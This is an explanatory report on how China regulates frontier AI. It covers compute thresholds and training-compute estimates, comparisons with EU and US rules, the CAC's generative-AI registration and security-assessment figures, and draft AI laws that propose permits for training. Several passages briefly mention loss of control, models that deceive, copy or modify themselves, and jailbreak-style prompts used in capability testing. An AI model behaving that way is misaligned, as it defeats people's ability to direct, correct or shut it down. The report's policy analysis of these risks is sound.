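# Chinese regulation of frontier AI: compute thresholds, licensing and the prospects for joint limits

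## Compute thresholds, licences and China's AI regulators

China and the United States are the two main centres of artificial intelligence (AI) development, and companies in both countries train frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. A company generally has to pass a state check before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service, such as a chatbot. But as far as published rules show, a Chinese company needs no permission to train a model of any size and faces no cap on the computing power it uses. In October 2026 the government proposed a test based on computing power, but only for the export of models. It remains unclear whether Beijing would restrict frontier training, alone or by agreement with Washington.

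A government can regulate an AI model during training, the weeks or months of computation that produce it; at release, when a company opens it to users; or at transfer abroad, when a company hands the model or the technology behind it to someone in another country. A rule that covers one of these stages doesn't cover the other two. China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, do not apply to an organisation that develops the technology without offering it to the public in China, according to the law firm White & Case. A laboratory could therefore train a very large model and use it internally for a year without having any obligations under those measures. People who worry about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system, have reason to worry about this internal use as well.

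### Measuring a training run

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single addition or multiplication. Chip makers quote the speed of their chips in FLOP per second, which is easily confused with this total.

A language model consists largely of parameters, numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the computer first runs the model forwards to get a prediction. That takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. The sum is the rule of thumb in Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide by a research group that tracks the growth of AI:

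training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. Epoch AI counts only this "active" part because the rest requires no operations for that token.

The estimated training compute of DeepSeek's V4-Pro depends heavily on which parameters are counted. According to DeepSeek (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The model's download page says that pre-training, the long first stage of training, used more than 32 trillion tokens. Six times 49 billion times 32 trillion is about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold for the European Union's strictest rules for AI models. Someone who used all 1.6 trillion parameters instead would get about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model had passed the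 American thresholds as well as the European one.

Even the better figure does not settle whether V4-Pro crosses the European threshold. "More than 32 trillion" tokens might mean 34 trillion, which would be about enough to cross it. DeepSeek also trained the model further after pre-training, and the EU counts that compute, so an extra 6% or so from this later training would also be enough. In July 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, set out what to count in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Under these guidelines, developers include the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even data they later discard, but can leave out the training of "parent" models in distillation, a technique in which one model learns from the outputs of another. DeepSeek made V4 by training specialist versions for different subjects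 and then distilling them into one model. People could reasonably disagree about how much of the specialists' training belongs in the total.

One can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that speed they reached in practice. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a developer used 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. At half of peak speed, that comes to about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy 25,000 of these chips for about three months.

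Developers can estimate their own training compute fairly well, and the European Commission asks them to get within 30%. Outsiders' estimates are much less accurate. Epoch AI gives a margin of error of a factor of three for its most confident estimates and about 31 for its speculative ones, including its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4. The latter margin is larger than the gap between the European and American thresholds, which differ by a factor of ten. A regulator enforcing a compute threshold therefore has to rely on developers' reports or have some access to their data centres.

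### Why governments use compute, and where it misleads

The main advantage of compute as a measure is that it can be estimated before a model exists to be tested. A developer has to plan a large training run and reserve chips for it, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will use before it begins. The European Commission therefore expects developers to make their estimate before pre-training starts. Compute also combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in a single number, and it tracks ability to a degree. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) cites the link between training compute and scores on standard tests.

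Training compute is a rough measure of danger, and the European Commission calls it "an imperfect proxy" for what a model can do. A model that only forecasts the weather may take 10^24 FLOP to train and still be no help to someone writing malware. The Commission uses 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but it had to exclude weather models, chess programs and similar systems. Compute can also understate what a model can do, because a small model can gain much of a large one's ability through distillation without the large one's training compute being counted in its total.

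A fixed compute threshold set at the frontier would soon cover fairly ordinary models. The first model Epoch AI identified above 10^26 FLOP was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025. Extrapolating from the trends of that spring, Epoch AI expected about 30 notable models above that level by the start of 2027 (between 10 and 80, depending on investment) and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

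Whether governments should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on its purpose. If the aim is a short list of the most advanced models, the threshold should rise as training runs grow. If the aim is to catch every model above some fixed level of danger, it should fall, because developers learn to get the same ability out of less compute. A law that contains only a number leaves this choice open, and the choice would matter much more for a ceiling on training than for a reporting rule.

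The EU has leaned towards the short list. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which includes amendments up to 27 July 2026, says the Commission must adjust the threshold to reflect the state of the art. The threshold is still 10^25. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

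The alternative is a capability threshold, a level of measured ability, for example in cyberattack, above which a duty or restriction applies. This is closer to what people fear, but testers can't measure a model's abilities until most of its training is done. The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. Its legal test is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them, though the developer may try to rebut this, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line.

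### Permission, filing and notice

Some thresholds in AI rules trigger a licensing, notification or registration requirement rather than set a limit, and much confusion comes from treating them all as limits. A company that needs a licence must wait for an authority's permission before it begins an activity. A company with a duty to notify tells the authority what it is doing and carries on. Registration falls between the two, with the company filing documents and the authority entering it on a record. If officials can refuse the filing, registration works much like a licence, so how China handles filings for generative AI services in practice matters more than the word "registration".

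According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the European compute threshold or learning that it will meet it. Since developers estimate their compute in advance, the notice can reach the Commission before training starts, but the developer does not have to wait for an answer. The developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject that argument, but this dispute is about which duties apply, not whether the training run may go ahead.

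According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those duties mean the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Models with open weights, whose trained parameters anyone can download, get no exemption at this level. The rules cover any company, including a Chinese one, that puts its model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model.

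The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. The EU postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026 but, according to the National Law Review, did not change the timetable for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can now evaluate models before release, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The power to restrict market access is a real constraint on release, but it would not affect a company that trained a model and kept it out of Europe.

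The American thresholds are ten times higher and trigger lighter requirements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. California and New York then used the same threshold in state transparency laws. Both states reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a laboratory that trained a very large model but had few customers would avoid most of those duties.

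| Rule | Threshold | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission; testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force, with fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Published safety framework; incident reports, normally within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Published safety framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
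| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 | Reports on training and safety tests to the federal government | Rescinded in January 2025 |

None of these rules requires a licence to train a model. A developer that files its notices and publishes its documents may train a model of any size. China's draft export list of October 2026 also uses the figure 10^26, but to help decide which models a company may export.

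### Who makes China's rules, and how binding they are

China has no single AI law or AI regulator. The agency that comes closest to being one is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online services. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, an overview for lawyers, the CAC has led the drafting of most AI-specific rules and runs the related filings and security assessments. TC260, a national committee that works under the CAC's guidance, writes the standards for cybersecurity and AI safety. The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) administers export controls. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and helps write its technical standards and ethics rules, while the Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research policy. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning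 agency, supports the building of AI infrastructure.

Several of these bodies exist mainly to promote growth, but they also help write the restrictions. The NDRC and the science and industry ministries issued the Interim Measures jointly with the CAC, the police and education ministries and the broadcasting regulator. If China ever drafted a cap on training compute, the agencies responsible for expanding compute would probably have a say, which makes a cap hard to imagine without a decision from the top leadership.

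Chinese rules differ in legal force. Laws passed by the National People's Congress, the national legislature, rank highest among the rules relevant here, followed by regulations of the State Council, China's cabinet. The laws that apply to AI deal mainly with cybersecurity, data and personal information. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in effect since 1 January 2026, added a general article on AI. It commits the state to supporting innovation and strengthening safety supervision but, according to Legal 500, sets no detailed duties for companies.

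Departmental measures, issued by one or more ministries or agencies, rank below them but are still binding. Most of the AI rules that companies deal with day to day, including the Interim Measures, are of this kind. In its survey *Artificial Intelligence in China*, the law firm DLA Piper lists warnings, the suspension of services or business licences, and blocking among the possible sanctions.

One set of departmental measures may apply earlier, during development. In 2026 the industry ministry and other departments issued trial measures on ethics review, which require organisations to submit AI work to an ethics committee, and some of it to outside experts. Legal 500's examples of work that may need outside review are systems that can influence human behaviour, models with a large effect on public opinion, and highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings. These examples describe what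 a system does, and none mentions an amount of compute.

Chinese standards with the prefix GB are mandatory, such as the 2025 standard on labelling AI-generated content. Those with the prefix GB/T are recommendations, but regulators consult them when judging whether a company has complied with the law. Companies also use the GB/T standard on the security of generative AI services as a guide when preparing their filings, so it would be unwise to ignore it.

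Frameworks are not binding. The best known is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version dates from September 2025. According to Legal 500, the framework has influenced later measures and standards, so it is a useful sign of where official thinking is going.

Jernite, Chen and colleagues point out in *China's AI Policies* that under China's Legislation Law, a local rule is invalid if it contradicts national law. Chinese provinces and cities therefore have little room to set their own compute thresholds, whereas California and New York have each written one for developers into state law. A lasting limit on training would have to come from Beijing, as a law, a State Council regulation, a departmental measure or a mandatory standard. A 10^26 threshold in a TC260 framework would only be advice, but a company that disregarded the same threshold in a final export rule would be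 breaking the law.

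## Registration of generative AI services since 2023

Whether service registration works as a licence depends on how officials handle filings, and the law leaves much of that open. The CAC and six other central regulators issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services on 10 July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures took effect that August. Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. The English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), part of an online collection of AI laws, contains no deadline for the regulator's answer, no grounds for refusing a filing and no right of appeal. Much of the procedure has developed in practice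 since then.

### From the laboratory to the public

Article 2 of the Measures exempts work not offered to the public. The exemption covers a large language model that a company trains and keeps in-house, even if the company hopes to offer it later as a chatbot. Article 2 does not limit the size of an exempt model or how long the exemption lasts, and the company does not have to tell the CAC that it is training the model. Article 6 commits the state to promoting generative AI infrastructure, so the Measures lean towards expanding computing power.

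A company that plans to launch a service still has to consider the rules during training. Article 7 requires providers to use data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, and have consent or another legal ground for using personal information. The national standard for the security assessment also calls for records of the checks a company made on each data source before collecting from it, which would be hard to reconstruct a year later. These duties affect what goes into the training data but do not limit the size of the training run.

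The trial measures on ethics review come closer to a check on research itself, and could cover some training projects. But the organisation sets up the committee that does the first review, according to *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins.

The duty to register arises when the company opens the model to the public or offers it through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. The Measures do not define "public opinion properties", but a general chatbot that discusses the news with anyone who signs up clearly has them. The Measures do not cover a tool that one factory uses to read its own maintenance logs. The definition of a provider does not mention publishing a model's weights for others to download, so a laboratory that released open weights and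 ran no service of its own could at least argue that it need not register.

Before filing, the company has to assess its service. TC260 explained how in a February 2024 technical document, TC260-003, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The company could run the tests itself or hire an outside assessor. It had to record a result for every provision, attach evidence, and submit the report with its filing. If it did the assessment in-house, its legal representative, the person responsible for the assessment and the person responsible for the legal part of the assessment all had to sign the report. A company that failed a provision could show that a different measure achieved the same effect, or explain how it planned to comply later. The report would then conclude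 that the company partially met the requirements.

The papers go to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and the service completes its registration with the national CAC, according to the CAC's latest notice on registered services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The current national standard is meant for regulators and outside assessors as well as companies, so officials can rerun the same tests on the model. There is no public record of how often they do so or how often a service fails. The CAC's notices cover only the services that succeeded, so the refusal rate cannot be calculated.

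Registration in Beijing takes about two months on average, after officials shortened the process by giving companies one-to-one guidance. City officials gave that figure at a press conference in February 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), and said that 216 models in the city had registered, more than anywhere else in China. Two months is a noticeable delay when competitors release new models every few weeks, but it is short compared with the time a laboratory takes to develop a frontier model.

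Once registered, the service must display the model's name and filing number prominently or on its product page. An app that only calls a registered model through an API goes through a lighter procedure (登记) with the local office alone. TC260-003 required anyone building a service on another company's base model to choose a registered one, so a Chinese start-up could not build a chatbot on an unregistered foreign model.

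If the CAC rejected the filing, our Beijing company could not offer the model to the mainland public until a later filing succeeded. It could still train the model and use it internally. The Measures would not stop it from serving customers abroad, though since October 2026 some transfers of AI technology have required a separate export registration.

Breaches after launch can have more serious consequences. Providers that discover illegal output must stop it, correct the model through further training or other means, and report to the authorities. Inspectors may ask them to explain their training data and algorithms. Regulators first apply the penalties in existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning or public criticism or order a correction, and then suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious.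 The Measures add no fine of their own. In July, *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reported that the first phase of a CAC campaign had dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information. It is unclear how many of those products had skipped registration and how many had registered and then broken content rules.

### The security assessment in figures

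The current standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and is available in English as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). It kept nearly all the numbers from TC260-003. The company writes its own bank of test questions, which must meet minimum sizes, and an assessor draws a random sample from it.

| What the assessor checks | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Required result |
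|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | None | 4,000 items for each type of data | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, by software | None | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 by hand and 1,000 by software | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 | At most 5% refused |

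An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks, including incitement to subversion and disclosure of trade secrets. A model can pass with 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000. The test is stricter than this allowance suggests, because the assessor counts the model's own answers before any filter in the finished product removes them. The model can also answer up to 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse.

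The company also checks data before training. It samples each source, such as a website or a purchased dataset, and may not collect from it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy" (不良, a term in Chinese internet rules for content that is undesirable but not necessarily illegal). It samples again after collection and applies the same limit. It also keeps a list of at least 10,000 keywords for filtering, which it should update every week, and refreshes the question banks every month.

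A few requirements changed between the two documents. The 2025 standard requires a separate hand-checked sample of 4,000 items for each of text, images, audio and video, whereas TC260-003 required one sample from all the data. TC260-003 called for suspending or otherwise restricting users who entered illegal or unhealthy material three times in a row or five times in a day, while the 2025 standard lets each company choose the number. TC260-003 also required companies to assess their chip supply chain, particularly whether supply would be continuous and stable, but the main text of the 2025 standard does not.

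It is unclear how strictly regulators hold companies to these figures. The 90% pass rate is in the main text of the standard, but the sizes of the question banks, the samples and the refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference", and the whole document is formally a recommendation. CSET questions how enforceable its stricter parts are, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. Companies including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and MiniMax helped draft the standard, alongside state bodies such as the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the police ministry.

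### Political content and dangerous capability

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, seven concern the rights of individuals, and two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

The political share of the question bank depends on what counts as political. Three of the eight core-values risks are plainly political: inciting subversion of the state, harming national security or the national image, and inciting separatism or undermining unity. The other five cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and pornography, false information, and anything else the law prohibits. Each of the eight needs at least 50 questions in the bank of 2,000, so the core-values group makes up at least 20% of the bank and the three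 plainly political risks at least 7.5%. The standard assigns only 1,130 questions to particular risks, and a cautious company might well use many of the other 870 for political topics.

The questions that a model must not refuse are also largely about China. Nine of the thirteen required topics are the country's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs. A chatbot that refuses to respond whenever a user mentions the government would therefore fail. The company has to train the model to give acceptable answers, which is considerably harder than blocking keywords.

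The list of 31 risks names none of the dangerous capabilities that people worry about in frontier models, such as cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, and loss of control. A careful company would probably include a question about making a nerve agent under national security, terrorism or harm to health, but the standard sets no minimum number of such questions.

Under the general provisions of TC260-003, providers were to watch for long-term risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and pay attention to the use of AI for writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The document set no test, question bank or pass rate for any of these risks, and the main text of the 2025 standard no longer has the clause. TC260 still covers the subject in its separate, non-binding safety framework, but the standard supporting registration became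 narrower while models were becoming more capable.

Adding a few hundred questions about weapons would not fully solve the problem, because the assessment measures how a model answers a sample of questions. A test for a dangerous capability needs to measure the most the model can do, for instance when a skilled user gives it tools, many attempts and a prompt designed to get round its refusals. A model that can break into a power company's network would meet the refusal standard if it declined 95% of requests to do so. A 10% rate of unacceptable answers may be tolerable for stereotypes or copyright, but it is far too high for help with a pathogen.

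### The softer text of July 2023

The CAC published a stricter first draft in April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT (AGORA, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*). The draft applied to the development as well as the use of generative AI products for the public, and it had no exemption for research. It would have required every provider to submit a security assessment to the CAC before serving the public, whether or not its service could influence public opinion.

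Some of the draft Measures' demands were probably impossible to meet. Providers had to guarantee that their training data was true, accurate, objective and diverse, and that their models' output was true and accurate. The final Measures require them to take effective steps to improve the quality of the data and the accuracy of the output. If a model produced prohibited content, the draft gave the provider three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. The final text requires correction but sets no such deadline. It also drops a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (up to about $15,000) and adds passages on encouraging innovation, sharing computing resources and opening public data for training.

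For frontier training, the new exemption in Article 2 matters most. *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》的五大要点解读* (陈, 2023), a commentary from a Beijing law firm, lists the clearer scope first among the five main points of the Measures. A laboratory reading the April draft could reasonably have worried that the CAC would regulate development itself, but the July text explicitly exempted work kept from the public.

It is hard to establish who won which change, because officials redrafted the measures in private. Chinese legal scholars and technology companies had openly criticised the draft, and its demand for truthful training data was an obvious target because large models learn from huge quantities of web text. There was probably pressure from inside the government too. The CAC, whose central concern is online content, issued the draft alone, but the agencies responsible for growth also signed the final version.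 The exemption is the kind of change they would be expected to want, though their signatures don't prove that they demanded it.

In the revision, which took three months, Beijing kept most of its controls on what chatbots tell the public and dropped nearly all of those on how laboratories develop models. Chinese laboratories were well behind OpenAI in 2023, and a heavy burden on research would have set them back further. This is some evidence that Beijing would resist unilateral limits on training while it is trying to catch up, but weaker evidence of what it would accept if American companies were under the same limits.

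### Counting users and influence

Chinese rules on online services tend to depend on how many people a system reaches and whether it could sway them. The phrase about public opinion and social mobilisation predates 2023. According to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, an overview by three lawyers at the firm Han Kun (解, 任 and 周, 2026), it also determines who must file under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and the 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated text, images, voices and video.

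Five agencies led by the CAC issued the rule on AI companions on 10 April 2026. Since 15 July, it has applied to services that imitate a human personality and maintain an emotional relationship with the user. A provider must carry out a safety assessment and report to the provincial CAC when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A Japanese translation of Article 22 by the law firm City-Yuwa (2026) confirms that either figure triggers the requirement in the final text.

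Even small services need an assessment when they launch as companion services or add companion features to an existing product. A major change caused by new technology, or a risk to national security or the public interest, also triggers one. The user thresholds therefore serve mainly to have services assessed again as they grow. The assessment covers how many people use the service, for how long and at what ages, and how the provider trains the model and handles users in crisis. The provincial CAC reviews the reports in writing every year and may order a new assessment or inspect a provider that failed to do one. App stores must confirm that a companion app has completed its assessment and filings before they list it. Fines range from 10,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), with the upper half of that range for harm to people's life or health.

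A threshold based on user numbers makes sense for harms such as emotional dependence, because an app that encourages it does more damage with a million users than with a thousand, and the model behind it may be small. A regulator can also check the number fairly easily. The measure does not work for frontier risk, because a modest companion app can reach the threshold while the country's most capable model might be used only by 200 engineers in one laboratory and have no public users. User numbers also become known only after launch, which is too late for any check on training. The companion rule also excludes work assistants and scientific research, two of the areas in which frontier models are most useful.

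A government could regulate by both public reach and compute, requiring registration for services with large audiences and a separate notice for very large training runs. China has built a registration system in some detail but has not begun to build a notice system for domestic training runs.

### A licence or a content check

By the CAC's latest count, 1,245 generative AI services had completed registration by 31 October 2026, and local offices had listed another 955 apps and functions that use registered models. At the end of 2025 the totals were 748 and 435, according to *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026), a summary of official figures by the regulatory news service MLex. The number of registered services grew by about two-thirds in ten months. Additions in September and October included three services that run on phones and one companion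 service.

There is a good case that registration is in effect a licence for public services. The company prepares a detailed file and usually cannot launch until the CAC has accepted it. The service must then show its registration number, and a later breach can lead to suspension. Article 20 also allows the authorities to use technical measures against services from outside mainland China that do not comply, which in practice can mean blocking them. The modest formal penalties do little to weaken the case, because keeping a chatbot off the Chinese market for six months would hurt a large AI company far more than a fine of 100,000 yuan.

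Registration differs from a licence in legal form. Article 23 of the Measures covers administrative permits separately and requires them only where another law or regulation does. China's Administrative Licensing Law bars ministries and agencies from creating new licences through departmental measures, which may be one reason the CAC uses filings. A company applying for a licence would have statutory deadlines and a right to reasons for a refusal. The text of the Measures provides neither for registration, so in this respect registration may give officials more discretion than a licence would.

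The 1,245 accepted registrations, and the coaching that officials in Beijing give applicants, suggest that the CAC uses this discretion more to shape services than to keep them off the market. However, the figures could leave out many failed attempts, and companies that expected to fail may never have applied.

The opposing view is that registration checks content and does not address frontier risk. The evidence for this view is even stronger, because Article 2 excludes internal models, public influence is what triggers registration, and the standard sets no test for the most dangerous capabilities. The two views are compatible because they concern different stages of a model's life cycle. China comes close to licensing public chatbots but does not license the training of the models behind them. The lack of licensing for training matters more to someone whose main fear is a model that escapes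 control or helps design a weapon inside a laboratory.

Registration could still make a future limit easier to enforce. The CAC already has a file on each large model service offered to the public and can question the companies about their training data and algorithms. Most leading Chinese laboratories want access to the home market, so the threat of a slow or failed registration might persuade them to report large training runs even without a new law. The threat would be weaker for a company that sold only abroad or kept its best model for itself, and it would not apply to a state laboratory with no public service. To cover those cases, Beijing would have to narrow the exemption in Article 2 or pass a separate rule on development. Some Chinese scholars have proposed the latter in draft AI laws that would require licences for certain kinds of AI.

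## Draft AI laws and their licensing proposals

Since ministries can't create new licences, a general AI law would be the obvious place for a licence to train models. The government has planned such a law since 2023, and at least four groups of legal scholars have published drafts. The oldest draft would require companies to get a permit before developing certain kinds of AI.

### Three years of legislative plans

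The State Council announced in May 2023 that it would work towards an AI law, according to Webster and Zhou's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*. It then planned to submit a draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress during 2024, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). As of late 2026, the government has not published a draft.

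The legislature has been vaguer. It included AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500, but the research and advisory group Concordia AI concluded in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, in late 2025 that an AI law was not an urgent priority. At the 2025 session, Quan Heng and several other deputies proposed a comprehensive law, and the newspaper Legal Daily put the proposals on its front page that June, according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025).

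In the meantime, Beijing wrote narrow rules for one problem at a time, an approach that Chinese lawyers call "small, fast and agile" (小快灵). Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), defends it in Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). He says China deals with urgent problems through separate rules and will write a unified law when conditions are ripe. *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pattern in self-driving cars and financial AI, where local experiments grew into national standards.

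The AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law fits this approach. The legislature added it as Article 20 on 28 October 2025, in the law's first revision since 2017. AI Safety in China points out that the article is in the chapter on support and promotion. It covers support for AI research, ethics rules, risk monitoring, and the supply of data and computing power. Under the article, the state's role is to help provide computing power rather than ration it.

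Official signals in 2026 were mixed. The justice minister, He Rong, promised in March to speed up research on AI legislation. In April, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for a unified law and that a systematic one would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. On 11 May, the State Council published a plan to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The legislature's plan, published the same day, set no date for a vote and listed the subject among its preparatory projects, which the Standing Committee considers only "as circumstances permit".

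In July a spokesman for the NDRC, the state planning agency, promised to speed up work on the AI law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026). At the same briefing he celebrated the release of trillion-parameter models by DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, so he evidently did not see the law as a way to hold back large models.

Wang Ruomeng, an official in the NDRC's high-technology department, gave the fullest recent statement on 3 November. She described two lines of work, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (覃, 2026), an article for the business news site Caixin. One is a basic, comprehensive AI law. The other consists of laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, together with safety standards and ethical norms covering AI from development to deployment.

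Wang was most likely talking about securing the supply of computing power, because the Chinese verb (保障) means to safeguard or guarantee. Her mention of it also carries less weight because most of her wording repeats the State Council's plan from May. The life-cycle standards could reach training, since they would cover development, but a standard can't create a licence.

On 26 November the National Data Administration asked for comments on twelve targeted measures to clarify property rights in data, encourage companies to pay for it, and promote its lawful use in training, according to Xinhua's *国家数据局拟进一步完善数据规则赋能人工智能创新发展* (2026). Companies would have to manage the risks of what their AI produces, but the main aim is to make training easier.

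### The standing of the scholars' drafts

The legislature has not taken up any of the scholars' drafts, and companies have no duty to follow them. The team behind the first draft offered it as a reference for lawmakers. Such drafts sometimes shape the official version, but Webster and Zhou point to a privacy law that scholars drafted in 2005 after a government office asked them to work on one. The project then stalled for years, and little of their text is visible in the law that took effect in 2021.

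The drafters have some access to government. According to MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024), experts from one company and 20 academies and universities produced the second version of the CASS draft, and the group included government advisers on AI legislation. One drafter of the rival text works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. The drafts are therefore decent evidence of which ideas are respectable in Beijing, but much weaker evidence of what the leadership will adopt.

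### A permit before training

A CASS team led by Zhou Hui, who works at the same institute as Zhi, drafted the Model AI Law. Its first version dates from August 2023 and is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). The main mechanism is a negative list, a published list of AI products and services that need a permit. Products and services not on the list need only a filing.

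Under Article 24, a developer must have the permit "before undertaking the research and development or provision" of a listed product or service. Article 71 counts training and optimising models as research and development. A laboratory would therefore need permission to train a listed model even if it never intended to release it. The Interim Measures exempt such in-house work, so the proposal would be a large change.

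An applicant would have to be a legal entity in mainland China with a Chinese citizen in charge. It would need specialist staff for safety and human supervision, an ethics review system, an emergency plan and a safety assessment report. The regulator would have ten working days to check the papers and 45 days to decide, with a possible extension of ten days. If the papers were complete, the process would take about ten weeks at most, not much longer than the two months that registration in Beijing takes on average. The regulator would also have to give written reasons for a refusal, which the Interim Measures do not require.

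The permit would cover a fixed period and scope. If technical improvements changed the risks, the developer would have to apply again, which could be a serious burden for a laboratory that updates its best model every few weeks. A developer working on a listed system without a permit would be ordered to stop and fined up to 4% of its previous year's revenue. The order would probably be the stronger deterrent for a young laboratory with few customers, since it would have little revenue to fine.

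The draft leaves open which systems belong on the list. Article 23 gives two criteria: how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, stole or misused it. It sets no compute threshold or capability test. The criteria also don't mention harm that a model causes without any attacker, although Article 4 requires that people can always supervise and control AI. The regulator could still list very large general-purpose models, but the draft does not require it to.

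Developers of foundation models, which other companies can adapt to many uses, have extra duties whether or not their model is on the list. They must manage security risks, publish a yearly social responsibility report, and set up an independent body, mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. The body would give outsiders some view of a large training run, though the draft does not empower them to stop it.

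A new National AI Office would issue the permits and lead the drafting of the list. The aim is to avoid what Chinese critics call "nine dragons governing water", where many agencies claim authority over the same issues. Mingli Shi, a commentator in Webster and Zhou, doubts that a new office would solve this unless the law also limited the powers of existing agencies. She points out that supervision stayed fragmented even after China's privacy law gave the CAC a coordinating role.

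The Model Law might be less demanding for ordinary chatbots than current practice. A provider outside the negative list would file within ten working days of launching its service, whereas today it has to register before launch. It is unclear whether the new filing would replace the existing one. According to Akin Gump, the second version, published on 16 April 2024, separated licensing from registration more clearly to avoid overburdening companies.

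### Compute as a trigger for extra duties

A month earlier, a group led by Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law published a competing draft, translated as Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*. It reserves its strictest duties for "critical AI". This covers AI in critical infrastructure, AI that significantly affects people's life, freedom or dignity, and foundation models that reach "a certain level in terms of compute, parameters, and scale of use".

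This is a compute threshold without a number, and it predates the government's export proposal by more than two years. The draft does not make clear whether a model must reach all three levels or only one. If it must reach all three, a company could keep a model of any size out of the category by using it only in-house, because its scale of use would be close to zero. If one is enough, the parameter count could bring in a mixture-of-experts model that took relatively little compute to train. The draft leaves such details to later standards.

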